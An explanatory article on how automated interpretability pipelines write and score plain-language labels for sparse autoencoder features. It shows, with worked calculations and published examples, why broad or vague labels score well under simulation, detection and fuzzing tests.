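# How automated scorers treat broad and vague labels for neural network features

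## How feature labels are written and scored

In automated interpretability, a language model writes a short, plain-language label describing what each internal part of another model responds to. A separate model call then scores the label by how well it predicts where that part is active. The practice began in 2023 with single neurons and now extends to millions of learned units. However, a label can score well even if it covers far more text than the part responds to, or if its wording is unclear about what it covers.

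### Features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small research model, the list has 512 numbers. Individual neurons are poor units of study because one neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of text. A common hypothesis is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and represents each one as a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many of the numbers rather than a single number.

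A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for such directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained theirs to rebuild each list of activations x as a weighted sum:

x ≈ f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Each d is a learned direction, and each f is a non-negative number that changes from token to token. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the f's, so nearly all of them are zero on any one token. Each f is a feature, and it is active on tokens where it is above zero.

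SAEs for large models can have millions of features. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained one with about 34 million on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and roughly 65 percent never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. One of the features that did fire was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. A smaller SAE they trained on the same model, with about one million features, had a feature that was active on errors in computer code, including division by zero, but not on a misspelling in English prose. At OpenAI, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

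Nobody can read through examples of every feature by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had already faced this problem with ordinary neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, they used GPT-4 to both write and score the labels. OpenAI, where they worked, released the results for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 and warned that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Later groups applied the procedure to SAE features and made it cheaper. The research group EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 by earlier methods.

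### One feature through the pipeline

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most widely copied version of the procedure. It gives the example of a real feature that is active on passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back".

Paulo and colleagues first ran the model over ten million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. The explainer, here Llama 3.1 70B, receives 40 activating examples picked from these records. Each example is 32 tokens long, with the active tokens between double angle brackets and their activation strengths listed underneath. The explainer must write a short description of what the examples have in common and may not list alternatives.

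The explainer's label for the feature in the illustration begins with "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", followed by a note that these often indicate a return or reversal. The example passages are all about going back, but the label's opening words fit "she walked into the shop" just as well.

Next the scorer, which may be the same model in a fresh call, receives the label and a set of passages that the explainer was not given. Some are activating examples, and others are negatives, on which the feature does not activate. In the illustration they include a remark about the term "regression" and a list that includes frozen pizzas. The scorer answers 1 or 0 for each passage, in shuffled batches of five. In their main experiments, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating examples per feature, ten from each tenth of the range of activation strength, and 100 negatives.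 The program compares the answers with the recorded activations, and the rate of agreement is the label's score.

Research groups write and score labels differently. Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4 five of a feature's twenty strongest passages and used GPT-3.5 as the scorer. On the public website Neuronpedia, the explainer setting *np_acts-logits-general* supplies 24 tokens around the peak activation plus the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. These choices affect how broad the label is. Neuronpedia also reports a newer method that works without examples. A natural language autoencoder, a model that puts internal activations into words, sometimes produces reasonable labels from the feature's direction alone, though these need testing as much as any other label.

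### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Simulation is the oldest test, due to Bills and colleagues. The scorer receives the label and a passage and predicts the feature's activation on every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations a over all tokens of all test passages together:

r = covariance(a, p) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of p)

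A perfect simulator scores 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the truth score 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves r unchanged, as Chen (2026) points out in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*. Among the first features in one of Cunningham and colleagues' SAEs, a label about the letter W scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11.

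In detection, the scorer judges whether the feature fires anywhere in each passage, but doesn't have to find the token responsible. This makes detection more forgiving than simulation. It also takes much less compute, so a researcher can test more passages and include weak activations as well as strong ones.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether all the marked tokens are instances of the label. Paulo and colleagues' prompt for the scorer includes an example where the label concerns positions in American football. A passage with "tight end" marked counts as correct, and one with "about" and "men" marked does not. To create incorrect items, EleutherAI's 2024 version marked the wrong tokens in passages where the feature was active, while Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz* marks random tokens in passages where the feature is inactive.

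Many test sets, especially those for simulation, use top-and-random sampling, which mixes the passages that activate the feature most strongly with passages drawn at random from the corpus. Including the top passages allows a test set to be small. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, scored each feature on ten fragments, 640 tokens in all. Most features fire so rarely that a random sample of that size would probably contain no strong activations.

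The tests only partly agree. Across 800 labels, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation scores. One of their labels, for web addresses that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the scorer only had to distinguish marked links from other kinds of marked text. In simulation, it had to predict which part of the address the feature responds to, which the label did not specify.

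### Who relies on the scores

Neuronpedia is the largest public catalogue of features. It hosts SAEs from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Alibaba and many academic groups, and users can search more than 50 million features and other directions by the meaning of their labels. A search for "deception" returns features whose labels are close in meaning to that word, even if the features respond to something else. Scores are one of the few quick ways to check a label on the site.

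Researchers also use the scores to compare SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, rated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including interpretability, which they measured by how accurately a language model predicts activations from labels. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, a July 2026 paper on a new SAE design, illustrates its two main groups of features with examples that all score above 0.85, and treats this as a sign that both groups are well explained. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the scorer sorts documents into bands by how strongly the feature should fire, and the paper checks each label by the rank correlation between these bands and the true ones.

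In such comparisons, a low average score may mean that the features are hard to interpret, that the explainer wrote poor labels for good features, or that the scorer applied good labels badly. The average alone is not enough to determine which. Paulo and Belrose (2026) raise this problem in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*.

### The prediction table

Detection and fuzzing both reduce a label to a yes-or-no prediction, and any such prediction has four possible outcomes.

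| | Feature active | Feature not active |
|---|---|---|
| **Label fits** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| **Label does not fit** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

In practice "label fits" means that the scorer answered yes. The table therefore records the label as one particular model applies it, misreadings included. Five measures follow from the counts:

- **Recall** is TP / (TP + FN), the share of activating examples that the label fits. Statisticians also call it sensitivity.
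- **Precision** is TP / (TP + FP), the share of passages fitting the label on which the feature is in fact active.
- **Specificity** is TN / (TN + FP), the share of negatives that the label correctly rules out.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and specificity.
- **Firing rate** is (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all texts or tokens on which the feature is active, provided that the table covers ordinary text and not a specially built test set.

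Suppose a label fits 80 of 100 activating examples and wrongly fits 10 of 100 negatives. Recall is 0.80, specificity is 0.90 and balanced accuracy is 0.85. Precision is 80/90, or 0.89, but unlike the other three measures, it depends on the ratio of activating examples to negatives in the test set. With 1,000 negatives and the same error rate, precision would drop to 0.44. Negatives make up a far larger share of ordinary text. For example, Neuronpedia lists a feature, with a label about the word "simulate" and its variants, that is active on 0.014 percent of tokens, or about one in 7,000.

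Balanced accuracy became the usual score because a scorer that answers yes to everything can get a high plain accuracy. EleutherAI's detection test had 50 activating examples and 20 negatives per feature, so such a scorer would have been right 71 percent of the time. Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, which gives that scorer 0.5, the same as chance. Paulo and colleagues' test sets had equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, so plain and balanced accuracy were the same. Randomly chosen labels there had a median score of 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing, while real labels had medians of 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

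Papers on feature labels use "specificity" in two senses: the everyday sense, in which a specific label is detailed and covers little, and the statistical sense, which is the share of negative examples that a label correctly rules out. Paulo and colleagues use both in a single paragraph, where labels written from the strongest examples have "higher specificity" and are also "more concise and specific". A label that covers little will rule out most negatives, but a label that covers many texts can also rule out every negative in an easy test, so "narrow" is a safer word for a label that covers few texts.

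Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" in yet another way, to mean how reliably a concept is present when its feature is active. They estimated it by having a model grade roughly 1,000 activations of each feature against the label. This uses only the left-hand column of the table, so it is a graded form of recall. They use "sensitivity" to mean how reliably the feature fires on text that matches the label, which corresponds to precision. They found sensitivity much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text that matches the label.

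### Broad labels and vague labels

A broad label applies to many more texts than the feature responds to. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on apostrophes, but not on all of them, because other features in the same SAE handle the apostrophes in "we'll" and "don't". "Punctuation" would be a broad label for any of these features. The label is clear, since two careful readers would mark the same commas, full stops and apostrophes on a page, but each feature would be inactive on nearly all of those marks. Whether a label is broad depends on the feature it describes, so "punctuation" would be exactly right for a feature that was active on every punctuation mark.

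A label's wording can make it vague, whatever feature it describes. Readers will disagree about which words fit "words that add context", since almost any word adds context to something. Neuronpedia's list of recently scored labels includes similar examples, such as "words and phrases associated with conjunctions and connections between ideas". The list also includes a more precise label, which covers closing brackets that complete a citation or a parenthetical remark.

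Broad and vague labels produce different errors in the prediction table. A broad label that the scorer applies correctly produces false positives but few false negatives, so its recall is high but its precision suffers. Its specificity also falls if the negatives include text that the label fits. A vague label can produce both kinds of error, and another scorer might make different predictions from it. Paulo and colleagues give the example of "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", a label for a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The label scored 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer rejected passages where the feature was active, such as "This is needed because Magento", and accepted others where it was not. On fuzzing, where the verbs were already marked, the label scored 0.90.

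## Why a label that is too broad can score well

Gao and colleagues describe a case from the 2023 neuron study by Bills and colleagues, in which a feature is active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label covering every "stop" is too broad for this feature, because it also fits bus stops and orders to halt. That label still got a high score under simulation, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the scoring method because it "disproportionately depends on recall".

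Bills and colleagues scored each label on ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five drawn at random. For this feature, the five strongest would contain "don't stop" or "can't stop", so a scorer given the label "stop" would predict activity in the right places. The label would lead to wrong predictions only where "stop" appears in other phrases, and the five random passages may contain none.

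Gao and colleagues call the result an "illusion" of interpretability, and they warn that it gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become sparser and more specific. Larger SAEs have sparser features because each token activates a smaller fraction of them. In Gao and colleagues' design, exactly k of the n features may be active on any token, so the average firing rate is k/n. Their densest SAE had 2,048 features with 512 active at a time, so its average feature fired on one token in four. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE had about 12 million working features with fewer than 300 active at a time, so its average feature fired on less than one token in 40,000.

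If a larger SAE divides the uses of a word such as "stop" among more features, each feature responds to a smaller part of the text containing that word, but a label for the whole word still covers all of it.

### A label about science

Suppose a feature is active on one passage in 1,000, perhaps on captions that mention the scale bar in a microscope image. The explainer labels it "text about science". This label fits 5 percent of all passages, including every passage on which the feature is active. In 100,000 passages of ordinary text, the prediction table would be:

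| | Feature active | Feature not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label fits** | 100 | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| **Label does not fit** | 0 | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is 100/100, or 1, and specificity is 95,000/99,900, or 0.951, so balanced accuracy is 0.975. But precision is only 100/5,000, or 0.02, so the feature is active on one in fifty of the passages that fit the label.

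Two other common measures are also low. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and here it is 0.039. The Pearson correlation between the label's yes-or-no predictions and the feature's activity is 0.14. When recall is 1, this correlation equals the square root of precision times specificity, so low precision lowers it.

The 4,900 false positives are only about 5% of the 99,900 inactive passages, so specificity is still about 95%, but they are 98% of the 5,000 passages that fit the label, so precision is only 2%.

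In general, let R be recall, F the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) and π the firing rate. Then:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − F) / 2

If recall is 1, the second formula becomes 1 − F/2, so a broad label that misses nothing loses only half its false-positive rate. For a rare feature, that rate is almost the same as the share of all text that the label fits, so such a label could fit a fifth of the corpus and still score 0.90. A label that caught 90 percent of the activating passages and never fitted a wrong one would score 0.95, less than "text about science" gets.

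The firing rate appears in the formula for precision but not in the one for balanced accuracy. With a firing rate of one in 1,000, the false-positive rate has 999 times the weight of recall in the denominator of precision. If the feature were ten times rarer and the label stayed the same, precision would fall from 0.02 to 0.002, while balanced accuracy would stay at 0.975 to three decimal places. Gao and colleagues warn about this effect, in which the label gets worse as features get rarer but the score hardly changes.

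### The same label on an evenly mixed test set

In ordinary text, correlation and precision both show that the science label is too broad. Reporting one of them may not be enough, though, because test sets rarely have the proportions of ordinary text. If a test uses 100 activating passages and 100 random negatives, as Paulo and colleagues did, the label fits all 100 activating passages and, on average, 4.9 of the negatives. Precision is then 100/104.9, or 0.95, correlation is also 0.95, F1 is 0.98, and balanced accuracy is still 0.975.

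Ordinary text has 999 inactive passages for each active one, but the test set has equal numbers of both. To build the test set, the tester keeps all 100 activating passages and discards 99,800 of the 99,900 inactive ones, which removes about 4,895 of the 4,900 false positives. The same label for the same feature will then look far more precise than it is, even if the scorer judges every remaining passage correctly.

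The odds version of the precision formula separates the part that belongs to the label from the part that the tester chooses:

precision / (1 − precision) = (R / F) × (π / (1 − π))

For the science label, R/F is about 20. In an even mix the second factor is 1, so a passage that fits the label is about 20 times as likely to be activating as negative. In ordinary text the second factor is 1/999, so the odds that a fitting passage is activating fall to 1 to 49.

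EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier and requires both high recall and high precision, but its 2024 detection test had only 20 negatives to 50 activating examples. With random negatives, the science label would produce one false positive on average, for a precision of about 0.98. This is higher than in the even mix because there are fewer negatives that could become false positives.

The table below shows the same calculation for labels of different breadth. In every row, the feature is active on one passage in 1,000, and the label fits all of those passages.

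| Share of all text that the label fits | Precision in ordinary text | Correlation in ordinary text | Correlation in an even mix | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (exact) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2% | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.991 | 0.995 |
| 5% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.952 | 0.975 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.817 | 0.900 |

The label in the third row is wrong on nine of every ten passages it fits, yet it scores within 0.01 of perfect on the evenly mixed test set. Chance makes small differences even harder to detect. The label in the second row is wrong on half the passages it fits, but about nine in ten sets of 100 random negatives contain no false positives, and on those sets it ties with the exact label.

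A tester who knows the firing rate could use the formula to calculate the precision for ordinary text from the measured recall and false-positive rate. But the error in the false-positive rate would have to be small compared with the firing rate. The tester would need about 10,000 random negatives to find even ten false positives for the label in the second row. Researchers have therefore tried near-miss negatives, which concentrate the test on passages where a broad label is likely to fail. They have also tried sanity tests that check whether a scoring formula penalises a label for becoming broader.

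The calculation is simpler than simulation because it uses yes-or-no answers for whole passages, while simulation also tests the label on the inactive tokens inside the strongest passages. Suppose a song lyric contains "can't stop" in one line and "bus stop" in the next, and the feature is active on only one of them. The label "stop" will then lose some credit in simulation. This gives some protection against labels that are too broad, but only when uses of the word that don't activate the feature occur near uses that do.

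### Broad labels on real features

*Beyond Activation Patterns* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses feature 11433 in the layer 35 SAE for Gemma-2-9B to illustrate the problem. GPT-4o-mini labelled the feature as scientific and statistical terminology, based on passages that activate it. Liu and Deng examined the model's weights instead and found that the feature promotes "among" as the next word. They call GPT-4o-mini's label superficial.

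Their method needs no text. At its last step, the model multiplies its activations by a table of weights, called the unembedding matrix U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Liu and Deng apply the same step to the feature's direction d alone:

token scores = normalise(d) × U

The tokens with the highest scores are the ones that the feature makes more likely. For feature 11433, the answer was "among".

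A feature that activates where "among" is a likely next word could easily be labelled as a feature for scientific or statistical writing. Statistical writing is full of phrases like "differences among groups", so the passages that activate the feature would often be scientific, and an explainer looking for what they have in common could pick out their subject. But the label also fits most other sentences in a scientific article, where "among" is never likely to come next. Random negative examples would rarely reveal that the label is too broad, because most of them are not about science or statistics.

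The weights show only what the feature does once it is active. They don't show whether it fires before "among" in all kinds of writing or mainly in scientific prose. A label about the next word would need its own test, which is complicated because the feature may be active where the model predicts "among" but the writer chose "between". A scorer that checked only the word in the text would count those activations as misses.

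Not every feature has a clear effect on the next word. Liu and Deng checked whether a feature's ten most promoted tokens had similar spellings and similar representations inside the model, and whether its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across the layers of Gemma-2-9B, about 26 percent of features passed all three checks. The exact share depends partly on their choice to set the thresholds at the median of a single layer. Still, for many features, the promoted tokens don't provide a simple way to narrow a broad label.

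Explainers can give the same feature a broad label or a narrow one. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 described one feature of GPT-2 small as "phrases indicating inclusion or comparison among multiple entities", while GPT-4o-mini described it as the word "Among" in statistical or analytical contexts. A layer 9 feature of Gemma-2-9B on Neuronpedia has the label "references to scientific methodologies or experimental results" and another about scale bars and other visual markers in scientific figures. If the second label is right, the first is too broad in the same way as the science label in the calculation, because it fits the methods section of every paper as well as the captions.

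For another feature in the same layer, GPT-4o-mini wrote "technical terms and codes related to protocols and performance metrics", while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote a label about instances of "pt" in programming code. Neuronpedia shows no score for either. The more detailed label isn't necessarily better, since an explainer may fix on a detail that only a few of its examples share. A score from a test with equal numbers of activating passages and random negatives would help catch that mistake, because the narrow label would miss activating passages, but it would help much less in catching a label that is too broad.

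### Measuring precision directly

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran the first independent test of highly scored labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They used the labels that Bills and colleagues had published for the neurons of GPT-2 XL. About 1,700 of these labels, the top 0.6 percent, had a simulation score of at least 0.8, which according to Bills and colleagues means that the label accounts for most of what activates the neuron strongly. Huang and colleagues drew 300 of these high-scoring labels at random.

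They took each label to mean that the neuron's activation is above zero on a text if and only if the text fits the label. They then built two sets of sentences for each neuron.

The first set measured precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label, and each went into its own sentence. Precision was the share of these on which the neuron was active. Because a language model supplies the matching text, the researchers don't have to search a corpus for it, even when it is rare.

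The second set measured recall. Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. Recall was the share that fitted the label.

Huang and colleagues had to interpret some labels before testing them. For example, they counted both end years in "years between 2000 and 2003". A manual check found that more than 95 percent of the sentences were valid, and the team removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 had most trouble with labels about spelling, so a small program decided which strings fitted those labels. Because the team removed ambiguous sentences, the results mainly concern labels that clearly cover the wrong text and provide little evidence about vague wording.

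Average precision was 0.64, average recall was 0.50, and average F1 was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real labels carried information. But the neuron was inactive on more than a third of the text that fitted a typical label. One neuron had a label about four-digit years and was active on "1959" but not on "2003". Another had a label about reflexive pronouns and was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

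Huang and colleagues use an invented case to show how such labels could have scored so well. Take a neuron that is active only on "2000" and give it the label "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally represented in the test text, precision is 0.50. In the original simulation test, the five strongest passages would all contain "2000", and the error would show only if one of the five random passages contained "2001". If p is the share of passages in the corpus that contain "2001", the chance of this is:

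1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of five random passages mentions it is about 0.5 percent. Even with a label as broad as "text about science", which fits one passage in twenty, all five would be about something else 77 percent of the time. The formula leaves out the five strongest passages. These may also contain errors, because a text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001. The formula therefore gives something closer to a lower limit on the chance of catching the mistake, although that limit is very low for a rare mistake.

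Precision in this study differs slightly from precision in the science example, because Huang and colleagues gave every listed phrase equal weight, however often it occurs in real text. If a neuron is active on the common members of a category and inactive on the rare ones, its label will score lower in their test than in a corpus. The result also depends on which phrases GPT-3.5 generates first. A list of 20 phrases for "text about science" might well include none about scale bars, and precision would then be zero.

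The recall figure may understate how well the labels cover strong activations. Any activation above zero counted, but Bills and colleagues' explainer wrote its labels mainly to describe strong ones, and some of the missed text may have activated the neuron only weakly. The same caution doesn't apply to the precision figure, because counting weak activations makes it easier for a listed phrase to pass.

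Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so among these high-scoring labels a higher score was no sign of a more accurate label. All 300 labels had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be weaker over such a narrow range. Simulation scores may still be useful for separating good labels from terrible ones.

The neurons could be part of the problem, since a concept may be spread over several of them. Huang and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear classifier to groups of neurons with similar labels. F1 rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with sixteen. But it also rose from 0.29 to 0.69 with randomly chosen neurons, so almost any sixteen neurons might have produced much of the improvement.

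The team also tested whether the neurons affected the model's output as their labels implied. For a label about years, they gave the model a sentence such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the neuron's activation with its value from a different sentence, and looked for a matching change in the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their labels suggested.

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision for SAE features, which are far more numerous, but judged it too expensive to do with GPT-4 simulation. For a narrow label that fits one passage in 1,000, a scorer has to read about 100,000 passages of ordinary text to find 100 that fit, then start again for the next feature.

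An improved version of Neuron to Graph replaces English labels with patterns that a program can match with little compute. It starts from up to 16 activating passages and cuts each one down to the shortest ending that still activates the feature at half strength or more. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank in turn, and if the feature stays active, that position becomes a wildcard. The resulting patterns are the label. The method measures recall on another 16 activating passages and precision on text that the patterns match.

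The results varied widely across features. For one active on words like "pranks" and "Puns", the patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another active in strings of digits, such as dates and serial numbers, precision was 0.06 and recall was 0.05. Such patterns can't express an idea like "text about science", so a feature may score low because no short pattern can describe it.

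Measuring both precision and recall also changed how two types of SAE compared. Gao and colleagues' own design keeps only the k largest activations, while the older one keeps every positive activation. With the same number of features and similar sparsity, patterns for the newer design had more than 1.5 times the recall but slightly lower precision. A score that depended mostly on recall would not have shown the drop in precision. The newer design still had the higher F1.

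Even directly measured precision is hard to compare across SAEs with different firing rates. In the densest SAE, where the average feature fires on a quarter of all tokens, a label that fitted every token would have an average precision of 0.25. In Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, the same label would average less than 0.000025. Gao and colleagues found the features of their densest SAE easy to explain because many were active so often that a simple pattern was usually right.

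## How test examples and the scorer's instructions let broad labels pass

In detection the scorer judges a whole passage, and in fuzzing it judges only the marked tokens. Because of this difference, the same broad label for the same feature can score close to chance on one test and close to perfect on the other, even if the scorer never makes a mistake.

### One label judged by passage and by token

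Suppose a feature is active on commas that follow city names, as in "Paris, France", and the explainer labels it "punctuation". Suppose also that one token in ten is a punctuation mark. The label fits every activating example, so recall is 1 on both tests, and only the negatives can lower the score.

In detection with 32-token passages, the chance that a random passage contains no punctuation is 0.9³², or about 0.034. A scorer that applies the label literally will therefore mark nearly 97 percent of the negatives as matches. Its balanced accuracy is 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

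If each negative example in fuzzing has one random token marked, that token is a punctuation mark only one time in ten, so specificity is 0.90 and balanced accuracy is 0.95. If the feature is active on one token in 10,000, it is active on one punctuation mark in 1,000, so the label scores 0.95 with a precision of 0.001.

More generally, let q be the share of tokens that the label fits, L the length of a passage and n the number of marks on each negative. If the label fits every activating example and tokens are independent of each other, then:

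detection balanced accuracy = (1 + (1 − q)ᴸ) / 2

fuzzing balanced accuracy = 1 − qⁿ / 2

The second formula contains qⁿ because a fuzzing item counts as correct only if every marked token fits the label. Each extra random mark therefore gives the scorer another chance to reject a negative example.

| Share of tokens that the label fits | Detection, 32 tokens | Fuzzing, one mark | Fuzzing, four marks |
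|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.984 | > 0.999 | > 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.862 | 0.995 | > 0.999 |
| 10% | 0.517 | 0.950 | > 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.969 |

With four marks, a label that fits half of all tokens still scores 0.97. Shortening the passages to 17 tokens would raise the detection score for "punctuation" from 0.52 to 0.58, because more of the negatives would contain no punctuation.

Real labels seem to benefit in the same way. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) includes labels and fuzzing scores for features of Pythia-6.9B, a research model. The score is the AUROC, the chance that the scorer rates a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. A label that begins "Numbers often used as identifiers, counters, or other reference values" scored 0.957. The passages printed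 with it all contain European street addresses, such as "Largo Augusto 8, 20122 Milano". Another label, "Short sequences of characters that appear to be fragments of words", scored 0.713, and every passage printed with it mentions Procter & Gamble. These passages are too few to establish what either feature responds to, but if they are typical, both labels are far too broad.

### When detection and fuzzing disagree

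The label "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", for example, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. Almost any passage might contain such a verb, and the detection scorer wrongly accepted a passage that ended "is better in the long run". Paulo and colleagues conclude that the label is specific enough about the type of token but "too vague on the activating context".

A scorer that applied a very broad label literally would accept nearly every passage and score about 0.5, so breadth alone does not explain the score of 0.43. Recall and specificity add up to 0.86, which means the scorer accepted negatives 14 percentage points more often than activating examples. Some of that gap may be chance, since the test had only 100 passages of each kind. The rest suggests that the scorer chose passages on some basis other than the label, which fits almost anything.

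Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection scores across 800 labels, so large disagreements are uncommon. But EleutherAI found no correlation between the two in its 2024 tests on GPT-2 when the explainer wrote labels from randomly sampled activating examples.

Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests, because a high fuzzing score with a low detection score suggests that a label names the right tokens but leaves out the context. This works for "punctuation" and common verbs, but not for the label "stop" on a feature that is active only in "don't stop" and "can't stop". The word is rare enough that random passages seldom contain it and random marks seldom land on it, so the label passes both tests, as in the first row of the table. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a feature is active on a token in general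 or only in a particular context.

### What the prompts leave to the scorer

The calculation assumed a scorer that applies the label literally, but the prompts can be read in other ways. In their detection prompt, Paulo and colleagues ask which examples "possess the feature" and give "male pronouns" and "text with negative sentiment" as sample features. A passage has the first feature if it contains a single male pronoun, while the second describes the passage as a whole. The prompt doesn't specify which sense applies to a label such as "punctuation". One scorer might accept any passage with a full stop in it, while another might accept only passages with an unusual amount of punctuation. The second scorer would reject most negatives, but also most activating examples, since a comma after "Paris" is not unusual.

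The detection prompt also contains an instruction to answer 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", although detection passages have no marked tokens. The same words appear in the fuzzing prompt, where they make sense.

Under the fuzzing prompt, an item is "only correct if every marked token is representative of the feature". Every token must fit, but "representative" can mean typical or merely acceptable, and a vague label gives the scorer little help in choosing between these meanings. For example, almost any marked noun or verb could be representative of "words that add context".

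The worked examples in the fuzzing and detection prompts favour a loose reading of labels. Both prompts use the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The fuzzing prompt's sample answers are positive for passages where the marked words are "running backs", "tackle" and "guard", none of which is a tight end. The detection prompt's sample answers are positive for a passage about tackles and guards but negative for one about a defensive end, which fits the label no worse.

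A scorer that follows the fuzzing example will go by a label's opening words and ignore the qualification. Many labels consist of an opening phrase and a qualification, including the one in Paulo and colleagues' illustration, which begins with directional movement and adds that the words often indicate a return. If the scorer ignores the addition, a careful qualification does not improve the score. With random negatives, the loose reading causes few errors, because few of them concern football or movement of any kind. It also helps the scorer accept activating examples that a strict reading would exclude.

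The fuzzing prompt also introduces the passages as "examples of text that contain this feature". That was true in EleutherAI's 2024 test, where every passage activated the feature and only the marks could be wrong. It is false when the negatives come from passages where the feature is inactive, and the wording may make the scorer more likely to answer yes.

### Wrong marks in the right passage

EleutherAI drew seven activating examples from each tenth of the activation range. It marked the active tokens in five and random inactive tokens in the other two, which gave 50 correct and 20 incorrect items per feature. When the team inspected individual features, they found that detection and fuzzing mostly agreed on activating examples, but fuzzing "utterly fails to classify mislabeled examples". They suspected that the task was too hard for the scorer, Llama 3 70B, and found this concerning because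 the wrongly marked tokens were chosen at random.

One possible reason scorers accept wrong marks is that the surrounding passage still fits the label. If the label is "text about science" and the passage is a caption for a microscope image, even a wrongly marked "the" is part of a text about science. A scorer that judges the passage and ignores the marks will accept it. Wrong marks in activating passages could therefore strictly test whether a label identifies the right tokens, but only if the scorer takes the marks into account.

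Scorers do much better when the negatives come from inactive passages. Chen reran Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. It rejected about 97 percent of the negatives, and its balanced accuracy was 0.861, which implies a recall of about 0.75. So roughly nine-tenths of the lost score came from activating examples that the scorer wrongly rejected. The scorer and the features differ from EleutherAI's, so the change of negatives may not explain all of the improvement. Still, if the scorer rejects nearly every negative for nearly every label, the negatives can do little to separate broad labels from narrow ones.

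### A rule that counts marks

Chen also asked how well a program could do on these tests without the label. Neuronpedia's test for each GPT-2 feature has 20 activating examples and five negatives. In an activating example, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30 percent of the highest in that example. In a negative, it marks random tokens, and the number it marks is the average number of active tokens in the activating examples, rounded up. Many active tokens fall below the 30 percent threshold, so negatives have more marks on average (3.6) than activating examples (1.9).

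Chen's rule answers yes if the number of marks differs from n, and no otherwise. It uses neither the label nor the text. Over 1,001 stored test runs for 500 randomly chosen features, it had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that originally scored the labels averaged 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring software. The reconstruction also reproduced the order of the items in every stored run.

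The rule has one unfair advantage, because Chen gives it the value of n. A version without n accepts any item with fewer marks than the largest number in the run. This version scored 0.905, and on 500 further features it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On 27 runs for Gemma-2-2B it scored 0.837, compared with 0.794, but the difference is too small to be conclusive with so few runs.

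The software that Paulo and colleagues released has a similar flaw. Its current version always marks the token at position 24 (counting from zero) in negative examples, but rarely in activating ones. A rule that checks only this position scored 0.978 on examples that Chen built by the same method. SAEBench avoids the problem because it uses detection, in which the scorer sees no marks.

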